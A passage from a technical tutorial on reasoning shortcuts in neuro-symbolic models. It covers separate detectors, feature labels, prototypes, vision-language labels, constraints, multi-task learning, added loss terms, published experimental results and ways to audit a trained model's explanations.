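A cleaner experiment could use Shah and colleagues' time series. With all 27 combinations equally common, the experimenter would group them into 27, nine or three labels, so that each label has one, three or nine conjuncts. The signals, network and training schedule would stay the same. A flexible detector would have no shortcuts with 27 labels, about 7.6 × 10¹² with nine and about 5.8 × 10²⁵ with three. A remapping picked at random would have an expected fidelity of 100, 33 or 11 percent, respectively. The experimenter could then compare measured fidelity with both predictions.

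Grouping the combinations also raises the accuracy of always guessing one label, from 4 to 11 to 33 percent, so the experimenter would have to report that baseline and check whether more training data closes the gap. In a separate series of runs, the experimenter could lengthen the conjuncts from three shapes to nine while keeping 27 of them, and report feature accuracy alongside fidelity. Repeating both series with a detector that processes each shape separately would show how much of the effect depends on the theory and how much on the network's ability to misidentify the shapes.

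## Supplying prior knowledge about the features

A detector trained only on task labels can learn any interpretation of the input that yields the right labels. Developers can rule out many wrong interpretations by supplying what they already know about the features. In Shah and colleagues' chess experiments, even pre-training on feature labels with many random errors raised fidelity from almost zero to at least 43 percent. Some remedies need few or no feature labels.

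### Separate and shared detectors

The cheapest remedy is to split the input so that the detector processes each object on its own. Suppose one network receives only the part of a dashcam image that contains the traffic light, and another receives only the part that contains the road. The two-feature driving rule permits 26 shortcuts for a flexible detector that takes in the whole image, but none for this pair of networks:

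- On "go" images, neither network may report anything. The light network therefore has to stay silent when the light isn't red, and the road network when the road is empty.
- If the light is red and the road is empty, the label is "stop". The road network reports nothing, so the light network has to report a red light.
- If the light is green and someone is crossing, the same argument forces the road network to report a pedestrian.

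Using two networks removes none of the 26 shortcuts if both receive the whole image, because the "pedestrian" network can still respond to red lights.

Objects of the same kind can also share one network, as the nine squares of the chessboard did. Sharing rules out readings that depend on position, and it makes better use of the data because each board gives the network nine examples instead of one.

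Separate processing eliminated shortcuts on exclusive-or and on digit addition when the training data covered every combination. Marconato and colleagues found that it did not when the data covered fewer combinations. On the earlier addition task with two even or two odd digits, they trained on only 16 of the 100 ordered digit pairs. Label F1 ranged from 85 to 99 percent across DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, but feature F1 was below 0.5 percent for all three. With one shortcut in this task, every training sum is correct even though the detector misreads every digit by five. For example, it reads 0 + 6 as 5 + 1 and 3 + 9 as 8 + 4.

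Symmetric rules cause the same problem even with complete data. In the Kandinsky task, each example has three images, and each image contains three objects that vary in shape and colour. The label depends only on whether the images share a pattern, such as "all shapes the same" or "exactly two colours the same". Renaming the three shapes, renaming the three colours or swapping shape with colour never changes a label, which gives 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 possible remappings. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) isolated every object before classifying it, but models trained on labels alone still identified only 33 to 39 percent of the features, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

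Isolating the objects is difficult or impossible for many inputs. Few datasets come with boxes drawn around each object, so builders often rely on object-detection software such as YOLO, whose mistakes then enter the training data. If the software misses a pedestrian, the feature network has nothing to classify. Some features, such as "the road is clear", do not belong to any single object.

### Labelling features

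The most direct remedy is to annotate features and penalise the detector for getting them wrong. This adds a second condition to the formula for counting shortcuts:

$$\text{number of shortcuts}=\sum_{r\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\big[\beta(r(c))=\beta(c)\ \text{for}\ c\in S\big]\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[r_i(c)=c_i\ \text{for}\ c\in S_L,\ i\in I\big]-1$$

Here S_L is the set of feature combinations for which annotators have labelled examples, and I is the set of features they labelled. The table shows the formula applied to the driving rule with a flexible detector.

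| Feature labels | Label-preserving remappings | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 26 |
| Both features, on images with only a pedestrian | 9 | 8 |
| Both features, on images with only a pedestrian or only a red light | 3 | 2 |
| Red lights only, on all images | 4 | 3 |
| Both features, on all "stop" images | 1 | 0 |

Labelling red lights everywhere leaves three shortcuts because, when the light is red, "stop" gives no information about pedestrians.

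With other rules, labelling only some of the features can rule out every shortcut. For exclusive-or on three bits, if annotators label two of the bits in every combination, the rule determines the third and no shortcut remains. But if they label all three bits in only seven of the eight combinations, three shortcuts remain, because a flexible detector can fit those seven and still output any of the four combinations that give the correct answer for the eighth.

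Marconato and colleagues therefore warn that, in the worst case, annotators have to cover every combination of features. That is impossible for the 21 features of BDD-OIA. Even labelling every feature in the dataset's 16,080 training images takes 337,680 judgements. Processing each digit separately reduces the burden, because what the detector learns from one labelled digit applies to every pair containing it.

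In theory, labelling only the 4s and 9s in the even-and-odd addition task removes all 35 shortcuts. The task's even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. Once a shared detector classifies 4 correctly, the sums determine 6 and 8, which in turn determine 0 and 2. Classifying 9 correctly determines the other odd digits in the same way.

When Marconato and colleagues supplied those labels, the models still did not learn a good detector. Feature F1 stayed near zero for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks and reached only 21.5 percent with the semantic loss. A detector that read only the 4s and 9s correctly would score about 20 percent, so the first two models had failed to fit even the labels they were given. Adding a penalty for using only a few of the ten digit values raised feature F1 to 88 percent for DeepProbLog and 99 percent for Logic Tensor Networks, so the labels had contained enough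 information, but ordinary training had not used it.

Feature labels can also reduce predictive performance. On BDD-OIA, they raised DeepProbLog's feature F1 from 39 to 61 percent but lowered its label F1 from 71 to 68 percent.

### Choosing which features to label

Marconato and colleagues suggest focusing annotation on features that the model must tell apart in later tasks, such as pedestrians and red lights. By contrast, confusing two types of obstacle may be harmless if every rule treats them alike.

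Takemura and colleagues calculated how many questions are needed to remove every remaining ambiguity. Each question asks for the correct meaning of one detector output, and the questioner can choose the next question after hearing the answer. Suppose there are k shortcuts, each output has v possible meanings, and the mappings that fit the theory disagree on d outputs. Then

$$\lceil\log_v(k+1)\rceil\ \le\ \text{questions needed}\ \le\ d$$

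The lower bound holds because q answers can distinguish at most v^q mappings. The upper bound holds because asking about every disputed output leaves no ambiguity about the mapping.

In the earlier example with four outputs, the outer two and the inner two each had to add up to 3, and eight one-to-one mappings satisfied both constraints. If the first output means 0, the last must mean 3, which leaves two mappings. Asking what either inner output means then identifies the correct one. Two questions are therefore enough, which matches the lower bound of ⌈log₄ 8⌉ = 2.

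The next table applies the bounds to the benchmark tasks. Its upper limits also use the fact that each well-chosen question eliminates at least one shortcut, so k questions are always enough.

| Task | One-to-one shortcuts | Minimum questions | Maximum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coloured shapes (Kandinsky), reduced | 3,455 | 4 | 8 |
| Rendered objects (CLE4EVR) | 5,759 | 5 | 8 |
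| Driving photographs (BDD-OIA) | at least 10,000 | at least 4 | 21 |

Takemura and colleagues propose choosing the questions by *uncertainty sampling*. The builder lists the mappings that still fit, asks about the output whose meaning varies most across them, and deletes the mappings that the answer contradicts. A complete list may be too long to compute for a task like BDD-OIA, but a partial list can still guide the choice.

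These numbers are optimistic as annotation budgets because they assume one-to-one mappings. Without that assumption, the first task in the table needs two answers instead of one, because nothing links the even digits to the odd ones. The bounds also assume that each output keeps the same meaning across all images. If a detector's "pedestrian" output responds to people on some roads and red lights on others, no single answer can correct it.

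Another approach is *active learning*, in which a program repeatedly picks the examples the model is least certain about and asks a person to label them. This works poorly with ordinary neuro-symbolic models, because if the detector confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the program never asks about that picture.

Marconato and colleagues report better results when they estimate uncertainty with methods designed to expose shortcuts, such as training several detectors and checking where they disagree. Asking about the most uncertain features then corrected shortcuts with fewer labels than standard active learning. Unlike uncertainty sampling over a list of mappings, this method doesn't require enumerating the mappings, but it does require a trained model and reliable uncertainty estimates.

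### Prototypes

The failure with 4s and 9s suggests that a few labels need a stronger hold on the detector. Andolfi and Giunchiglia achieve this with *prototypes*. Their detector f turns each image into a vector, known as an embedding. The prototype p_v for a feature value v is the average embedding of its labelled examples, and the probability of each value depends on the image's distance from the prototypes:

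$$q(v\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x)-p_v\rVert^2)}{\sum_w\exp(-\lVert f(x)-p_w\rVert^2)}$$

For example, if an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "3", 3 from the prototype for "8" and much larger from all the others, the detector gives "3" a probability of 0.88 and "8" a probability of 0.12. Training combines the usual label loss with a second loss for classifying the labelled examples by distance. It recomputes the prototypes from the same examples as the network changes.

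Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the benefit to the gradient of the label loss, which gives more weight to prototypes that an image is already near. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the gradient of an ordinary softmax layer, the standard output layer for classification, has the same form. The squared length of the embedding cancels out of the fraction above, so the formula is equivalent to a softmax layer with weights set by the prototypes.

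A more likely explanation is that the labelled examples set those weights. An ordinary network can swap the meanings of "3" and "8" by learning different output weights. With prototypes, it would have to place most 3s near the labelled 8 and away from the labelled 3, even though they look more like the 3.

The theoretical guarantee assumes that all images with the same feature value are closest to the same prototype, and that images with different values are closest to different prototypes. A prototype may still be assigned the wrong value, but under this assumption one labelled example corrects the error for the whole cluster, so it removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image with that value. If every value has a labelled example, no shortcuts remain.

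This is a strong assumption, because the detector must already separate the feature values correctly. The guarantee covers only the naming of the clusters, not whether training will form them.

The experiments therefore matter more than the guarantee. This table gives Andolfi and Giunchiglia's results for DeepProbLog, averaged over ten runs. In the "pre-trained" columns, an ordinary detector was first trained on the same labelled examples. For the first two tasks, those examples included more than 150 altered copies, such as rotated or shifted images.

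| Task | Labelled examples | Feature F1, labels only | Feature F1, pre-trained | Feature F1, prototypes | Label accuracy, labels only | Label accuracy, pre-trained | Label accuracy, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 digits | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Kandinsky | 9 objects | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 images | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

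On the addition task, one labelled image per digit was enough to correct nearly all the features. Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss improved by similar amounts, to feature F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98. With the semantic loss, however, label F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.74.

Part of the gain came from using the feature labels throughout training. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia alternated between feature labels and ordinary labels, a standard detector with the semantic loss reached a feature F1 of 0.94, almost as high as with prototypes. With the same schedule, DeepProbLog reached 0.81, with large differences between runs, and Logic Tensor Networks reached only 0.19. The standard and prototype detectors also had different architectures on this task, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the prototypes.

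The Kandinsky results add less support than they appear to in the table. The model trained on labels alone had an accuracy of 0.50 and a label F1 of 0.33, the same scores a model would get on a balanced test set with two labels by always giving the same answer. It had not learned the task, so its poor features were not a case of accurate prediction for the wrong reasons. Pre-training also came within 0.03 of the prototypes' feature F1. The prototypes' larger benefit was in label accuracy, which rose from 0.81 to 0.99.

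On the driving photographs, feature F1 doubled but remained very low, and the scores varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain. Label accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. The annotations may partly explain these results, because BDD-OIA's annotators marked a pedestrian only if the pedestrian was the reason for stopping. If people are crossing in front of a red light, the image may be labeled as having no pedestrian. Images that look alike can therefore have opposite feature labels, which makes a clean cluster impossible.

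Missing examples also lower feature F1. If a value has no labelled example, the method places its prototype at a random point near the average of the known ones. On the Kandinsky task, leaving out the example for one value reduced DeepProbLog's feature F1 from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving out two reduced it to 0.42. This is still better than the 0.25 from labels alone, but it is worth finding one example of each value where possible.

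### Vision-language models

Vision-language models have trained on very large collections of images and text, so they may already recognise the features. A builder can ask such a model whether each image contains a pedestrian and use the answers as feature labels, or build the detector on the model's internal representations. Marconato and colleagues consider the second option plausible for elementary features such as colour and shape, because matching images to captions requires a model to distinguish them. This knowledge is also independent of the theory, so the model may distinguish pedestrians from red lights even though the driving rule treats them alike.

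Prior knowledge from pre-trained models can also be wrong. Marconato and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* by Debole and colleagues and another by Wüst and colleagues, as evidence that these models can misidentify even basic visual features. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but Marconato and colleagues still advise caution in the August 2026 version of their overview. They also leave open whether the pre-trained models have reasoning shortcuts of their own.

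The kind of mistake a vision-language model makes matters as much as the number. As with a detector transferred from other equipment, the mistakes are likely to recur in similar images, and the label loss penalises only those that contradict the label. For example, when the label is "stop", the loss penalises describing a road with a pedestrian on it as empty, but not mistaking the pedestrian for an obstacle, because the car should stop for either.

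Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the labels are good enough. The builder needs to know how often the model confuses feature values that lead to the same label. A small manual check can show this for the most important features. For example, if a person finds no mistakes in 59 randomly chosen images of pedestrians, the builder can be 95 percent confident that the model misses fewer than 5 percent of pedestrians in such images, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the check finds mistakes, the corrected images can serve as labelled examples for prototypes.

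### Which source suits which situation

Builders can combine these sources, and structure often makes labels more effective. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia pre-trained DeepProbLog's detector on isolated objects for the Kandinsky task, a single network for both shape and colour reached a feature F1 of 0.58, while separate branches reached 0.91.

| Situation | Source to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
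| The input contains several similar objects that software can isolate | One shared detector, applied to each object | Whether the rule and the training combinations still permit shortcuts |
| A few features are critical for safety | Human labels for those features | Whether the labels cover images in which the features occur together |
| Feature values look distinct, but only a handful of labels are affordable | Prototypes, with at least one example of each value | Whether images with the same value form a cluster |
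| Features are common and visible, but there are no annotators | Labels from a vision-language model | How often it confuses values that lead to the same label |
| Features overlap or depend on the whole scene | Human labels on many varied images | Whether annotators and the theory define each feature in the same way |

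## Changing the theory or the training objective

Without feature labels, a developer can still make the theory more restrictive or add a term to the training loss. A more restrictive theory can remove any kind of shortcut. The added loss term cannot remove a shortcut that only swaps the names of the detector's outputs, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", because the swap doesn't change the term's value.

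### Adding constraints

A constraint is a rule that the features always satisfy. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding to the driving theory that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If someone crosses the road while the light is green, a detector that reports pedestrians as red lights would report red and green together, which violates the constraint. The semantic loss enforces the constraint during training by leaving forbidden combinations out of its sum.

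The detector can satisfy this constraint and still report a pedestrian as a red light. It can leave out any green light without changing the label, because the driving rule doesn't mention green lights. Six combinations of red light, green light and pedestrian can occur on the road. If all six occur in training, a fully flexible detector has 5,184 label-preserving remappings without the constraint and 1,024 with it. Even if the detector got every green light right, 27 would remain, because the constraint has no effect on images without a green light.

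A correct constraint never adds shortcuts, but no general result guarantees that it removes any. Finding a correct constraint also takes an expert, and some theories can't be constrained further. For example, Marconato and colleagues point out that nobody can add a rule to arithmetic without changing what addition means.

### Training on several tasks

*Multi-task learning* trains one detector on several labels for each input, with a separate theory for each label. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to training on a single task whose theory joins the separate theories with "and". A remapping therefore remains possible only if it preserves the labels of every task. The proof assumes that the tasks have the same features and mix of inputs.

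For example, the car's detector could also train on the ambulance rule, which requires a stop for pedestrians but not for red lights. This cuts the number of label-preserving remappings of the two-feature driving rule from 27 to four. A red light with no pedestrian now has a unique pair of labels, but an image with a pedestrian has the same labels whether or not the light is red, so a flexible detector can still confuse those two cases.

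The choice of the second task matters a lot. The two training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 leave 59 shortcuts for a detector that reads each digit separately. The overview considers adding a second label, either the product of the two digits or whether the first is greater than the second.

| Labels for the two pairs | Label-preserving remappings | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 59 |
| Sum and "greater than" | 15 | 14 |
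| Sum and product | 4 | 3 |
| Sum, product and "greater than" | 1 | 0 |

"Greater than" rules out the earlier shortcut that reads 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 1 is not greater than 4. It still permits a detector that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, because the sums remain 9 and 5 and the comparisons are still correct.

The overview mistakenly states that multiplication leaves no shortcut in this example. A sum and a product together determine two numbers but not their order, so the detector can still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, swap 2 and 3, or do both. The "greater than" label determines the order, so all three labels together allow only the correct reading.

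Marconato and colleagues used the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3) in their experiments. The pairs' sums, 1, 2 and 4, permit only one shortcut, which reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. Training on products as well as sums removes it, because the shortcut gives (0, 2) a product of 1 instead of 0.

Each extra task needs its own labels, and a natural task that removes all the shortcuts may not exist. A builder can count the shortcuts that would remain before paying for the labels.

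### Adding terms to the loss

| Remedy | Term or rule | Removes | Leaves | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Penalise features from which a second network cannot redraw the input | Merged values | Swapped values | Yes, if reconstruction is perfect and style is kept separate |
| Entropy maximisation | Reward equal use of all feature values across a batch | Heavy use of a few values | Swapped values | None |
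| Contrastive learning | Reward equal features for altered copies of one image and different features for other images | Merged values | Swapped values | None |
| Smoothing | Limit the probability of any one combination | Fully confident shortcuts | Mixtures of shortcuts | A bound on shortcut risk |
| Abductive selection | Train on the nearest combination that fits the label | No particular kind | Any shortcut already learned | Lower shortcut risk for a suitable distance |

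**Reconstruction** adds a second network, the decoder, which tries to redraw the input x from the detected features c and some style variables z, such as the slant of the handwriting:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{c,z}\big[\ln p(x\mid c,z)\big]$$

If the detector reads both 2 and 5 as 4 and the two digits are equally common, the decoder minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per image. If the detector instead swaps 2 and 3, the decoder learns to draw a 2 whenever it receives "3". It can redraw every image perfectly, although both names are wrong.

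With perfect reconstruction, only one-to-one remappings remain possible. For a flexible detector and a label with M conjuncts, the number of remappings falls from M^M to M!, which is from 27 to 6 for the driving rule. For three-bit exclusive-or, it falls from 65,536 to 576. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained DeepProbLog on that rule with a reconstruction term, and it still learned a shortcut.

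The guarantee also requires that the style variables carry no information about the features. If the style variables encode which digit the image shows, the decoder can redraw a 2 and a 5 even when the detector does not distinguish them.

**Entropy maximisation** averages the detector's predictions over a batch and pushes the averages towards an even spread. For k features, where feature i has m_i possible values and average prediction p̄_i, the term is

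$$L_{\text{ent}}=1-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{H(\bar p_i)}{\ln m_i}$$

H is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when all values are equally likely. The term suits digits that occur equally often, but it penalises a correct detector of a rare feature. If 5 percent of images contain a pedestrian, a perfect pedestrian detector has a loss of 0.71, while a detector that reports a pedestrian in half of all images has a loss of zero.

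**Contrastive learning** needs no decoder, so it is easier to train than reconstruction. Its usual loss, InfoNCE, compares an image with an altered copy of itself and with the other images in the batch. The loss falls as the copy's share of the total similarity rises. The alterations must preserve the features, which rules out turning a 6 upside down because it becomes a 9. If another image in the batch shows the same digit, the loss pushes apart two images that should have the same reading.

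**Smoothing** keeps the detector from becoming certain, for example by dividing its raw scores by a constant called the temperature. Suppose smoothing caps the probability of any one combination at 0.5. On an image with a pedestrian and no red light, a detector can assign 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "red light and pedestrian". This satisfies the cap and gives "stop" a probability of 1, but both combinations are wrong. A stricter version could require some probability for every combination, but then the correct label could never have a probability of 1.

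The limit penalises a confident correct detector as much as a confident wrong one. Adjusting the temperature after training doesn't change which value is most probable, so shortcut risk can fall while explanatory fidelity stays the same.

**Abductive selection** replaces the detector's current output c̄ with the nearest combination that yields the label y:

$$\hat c=\arg\min_{c'}\ d(\bar c,c')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\beta(c')=y$$

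The label often fits many candidates, such as the nine pairs of digits that *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) lists for the sum 10. In the version that *Curriculum Abductive Learning* describes, the program picks the candidate that the detector already rates most probable. A detector that has learned a shortcut therefore receives its own wrong reading as the next target. Abductive Reflection, a 2025 refinement that Gao and Jiang mention, learns to locate inconsistent predictions before the logic repairs them. It can't locate a shortcut's predictions this way, because they are consistent with the theory.

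Yang and colleagues nevertheless proved that abductive learning can have a lower shortcut risk than other methods if the distance d is suitable. According to an overview by Marconato and colleagues, the proof uses a distance that is always zero, so every candidate ties. If the program breaks the ties at random, a flexible detector learns to give each of the three explanations of "stop" a probability of one third. Its shortcut risk is ln 3, or about 1.10, whereas the risk of a confident shortcut has no upper limit. The risk is lower because the detector treats the three explanations as equally likely, so it still doesn't identify the right one.

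### The 2023 digit experiments

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested several of these remedies on the addition task with two even or two odd digits. A single network read each digit separately, and the data had 6,720 training and 960 test examples. They chose the settings by label F1 on validation data and then by the value of the added term, as someone building a model without feature labels would have to. The table gives mean F1 scores over ten runs, in percent. The last two rows add feature labels for the digits 4 and 9.

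| Added to training | DeepProbLog, labels | DeepProbLog, features | Semantic loss, labels | Semantic loss, features | Logic Tensor Networks, labels | Logic Tensor Networks, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 | 0.2 | 99.6 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 38.1 |
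| Reconstruction and feature labels | 84.0 | 1.9 | 99.3 | 61.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and feature labels | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

No remedy produced a good detector without feature labels. With the entropy term, DeepProbLog's label F1 rose by 13 points while its feature F1 stayed at 0.1, so anyone checking only the labels would have thought the remedy had worked. Logic Tensor Networks learned some digits with the entropy term but lost 16 points of label F1.

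Part of this failure was predictable. The task permits 35 shortcuts, and perfect reconstruction removes all but one, which misreads every digit by five. That shortcut uses all ten values, so entropy does not remove it either.

The rest of the failure came from training. Without any remedy, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three different digit values in the runs with the best label scores. One such shortcut maps every digit to 3, 5 or 7, so that 4 + 8 becomes 7 + 5. Adding a reconstruction term should have ruled out this shortcut, because the shortcut merges digits. But the term interfered with the label loss, and both models converged to mappings that did not fit the labels well.

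Multi-task learning did far better. For the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), Marconato and colleagues trained models on the sum alone, the product alone and both together, with 1,680 training examples.

| Task | DeepProbLog, labels | DeepProbLog, features | Semantic loss, labels | Semantic loss, features | Logic Tensor Networks, labels | Logic Tensor Networks, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
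| Sum | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Product | 100.0 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

The theory explains these results. The only shortcut for the sum task misreads all four digits, which is consistent with a feature F1 of zero. In the product task, 2 appears only with 0, so the product is 0 however the detector reads the 2. The semantic-loss model and Logic Tensor Networks learned the other digits but never read a 2 correctly. Only one solution fits both tasks, and all three models found it when trained on both.

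These are early results on very small tasks, and the second experiment used pairs where multiplication happens to remove the only shortcut. A similar gain is likely only where the shortcut count for the combined tasks is also zero.

### What later work changed

The largest later improvement on the even-and-odd task came from Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes, which use feature labels for one image per digit. Among remedies that do not use such labels, the 2026 overview still reports no formal guarantee for entropy maximisation or contrastive learning, and it lists no evaluations of added constraints, smoothing or contrastive learning on its benchmark tasks.

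A different proposal changes how the theory enters the loss. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, write the rules and constraints as a matrix in which each column stands for one logical statement or its negation. A rule's conditions with truth values w₁ to w_n are jointly true to the degree

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i-(n-1)\Big)$$

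A constraint becomes a rule that derives an error signal, and the loss pushes that signal to zero. Suppose the label is 5 and the constraint requires the digits 2 and 3. If the detector gives that pair a truth value of 0.9, the error signal is 0.1 and the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. Takemura and Inoue argue that linking each output directly to one logical statement discourages the detector from satisfying rules with partial truth values.

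Their first test shows how an added constraint can fail. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A detector can satisfy this rule without learning what a 6 looks like if it never reports a 9 for a rotated image. The semantic-loss model did this on every rotated test image and recognised none of the 6s. DeepProbLog also recognised none, and Logic Tensor Networks recognised 7.8 percent.

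The matrix method recognised 92.3 percent of the 6s, but DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, reached 97.7 percent without the matrix. On USPS, a second set of handwritten digits, the matrix method scored 42.4 percent and DeepStochLog 56.6 percent. NeurASP, which also links each output to one logical statement but uses a logic solver, recognised none of the 6s on either dataset. Takemura and Inoue conclude that the direct link is not enough by itself.

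Their second test used sums of the digits 0 to 4. It started with 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 and then added more sums. The table gives digit accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Four sums | Adding 0 + 2 | Adding 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | Adding 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | All seven sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
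| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |

Takemura and Inoue read these results as evidence that the matrix method and NeurASP resist shortcuts better, but the results support a narrower claim. Only the four-sum version has shortcuts, and both methods scored 41.1 percent on it. A detector would get that score if it read every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, which is the pattern a shortcut would produce.

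Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 determines all five digits. Any detector that fits the labels must then read the digits correctly, so the remaining errors come from poor training, not shortcuts. Logic Tensor Networks' 19.1 percent matches the score of a detector that always answers 0. The paper doesn't report label accuracy for this test, so it doesn't show directly which models failed to fit the sums.

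Another doubt is that the printed rules for the matrix method list only the pair 2 and 3, in that order, for the sum 5, although NeurASP's rules also allow 3 and 2, or 4 and 1. Taken literally, the matrix rules would give the detector the digit in each image, much as feature labels do. Takemura and Inoue describe the printed rules as illustrations, and the low score with four sums suggests that training did not enforce them in that form.

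The advantage also disappeared on the remainder task described earlier. With 25,600 examples and a divisor of 9, DeepProbLog read 89.5 percent of digits correctly and the matrix method 63.5 percent. With a divisor of 10, which permits the shift by five, no method exceeded 18 percent. The matrix method trained much faster, though, taking about 144 seconds compared with nearly an hour or more for DeepProbLog.

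### Remedies that conflict

Smoothing conflicts with both reconstruction and feature labels because, as Marconato and colleagues explain, it spreads probability over many combinations, while the other two require the detector to choose one. Smoothing conflicts with abductive selection for the same reason when that method supplies a single definite target.

Other combinations may help one model and harm another. In the 2023 experiments, adding entropy to reconstruction and feature labels raised DeepProbLog's feature F1 from 2 to 96 percent but lowered the semantic-loss model's from 62 to 47 percent. Each added term also has a weight to tune, and label scores are a poor guide to setting it. In the even-and-odd task, the semantic-loss model's label F1 stayed above 99 percent in every row of the results table, while its feature F1 ranged from 0.1 to 61.5 percent.

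## Auditing a trained model when feature labels are scarce

A builder may have a model that predicts labels well but a dataset with no feature labels. Label accuracy will not reveal a shortcut the model has learned. Four checks can reveal one, and they have different requirements.

| Check | What it requires | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate a random sample | True features for about 100 inputs | How many explanations are wrong, within a margin |
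| Train several detectors | The training data and the theory | That some of the detectors are wrong |
| Read the uncertainty | A model that can represent doubt between combinations | Which features the labels leave open |
| Change the rule or the combinations | Labels for the new task | That the detector fails outside its training task |

### Annotate a random sample

Suppose an annotator records the true features of 100 randomly chosen test inputs, and the model's explanation is correct for 63 of them. The 95 percent margin of error is

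$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.63\times 0.37}{100}}\approx 0.09$$

Fidelity is 63 percent, plus or minus about 9 points. If label accuracy is 95 percent, this sample of 100 inputs is enough to show that fidelity is more than 20 points lower. Halving the margin would take 400 inputs. If all 100 explanations had been correct, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that fidelity is above 97 percent.

The theory can make the sample more efficient. Under the driving rule, only one combination of features (no red light and no pedestrian) leads to "go", so if the model infers its label from the features it reports, a correct "go" label means that the features are correct too. If half of the test images are "go" and the model labels them all correctly, the annotator can use all 100 annotations on "stop" images. Finding 26 correct explanations there would again give an overall fidelity of 63 percent, but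 with a margin of error of about 4 points.

Rare features need their own sample, because a feature present in 5 percent of images will appear in only about five of the 100. The auditor should not use the detector to find these images, since the sample would then leave out the ones the detector misses. Annotators should work without seeing the detector's output, which could influence their answers.

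### Train several detectors and compare them

An auditor who has the training data can retrain the detector from different random starting points until each version reaches the same label accuracy, then compare the features they assign to the same inputs. Marconato and colleagues recommend this check when feature labels are missing. All detectors that fit the labels perfectly must agree if the task has no shortcuts, but different runs will probably find different shortcuts if it has many.

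Disagreement also limits how good the detectors can be. At most one reading of each input is correct, so at most the largest group of agreeing detectors can be right about it. For r detectors and N inputs,

$$\text{average fidelity}\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{size of the largest agreeing group on input } i}{r}$$

In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained 20 detectors on exclusive-or, using pairs of handwritten zeros and ones. All 20 solved the task, but 11 read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. An auditor without feature labels could have concluded from the 11-to-9 split that average fidelity was at most 55 percent. It was about 45 percent, because the larger group was wrong.

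Five detectors would usually be enough to expose this shortcut. If each new run has a 55 percent chance of learning the swap, all five will agree only about 7 percent of the time.

Detectors can also disagree because some images are hard to read. A confusion matrix between two detectors helps to separate the causes. If one detector reports "pedestrian" on almost exactly the images where the other reports "red light", they have learned different names for the same things. Scattered disagreement more likely comes from poor recognition.

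Detectors may agree on the wrong features because they have all learned the same shortcut. In the addition task with two even or two odd digits, a handwritten 4 looks like a 9. A detector that reads 4 as 9 must also misread the other even digits by five to get the sums right. Marconato and colleagues found that training often led to this reading, so several detectors could agree on every even digit and be wrong about all of them. Changing the optimiser or the network as well as the starting point makes a shared error less likely but cannot rule it out.

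### Why ordinary models are confident about wrong features

Most models are confident about features that the labels do not determine. Checking the detector's own probabilities for uncertainty would be easier, but it would miss these features.

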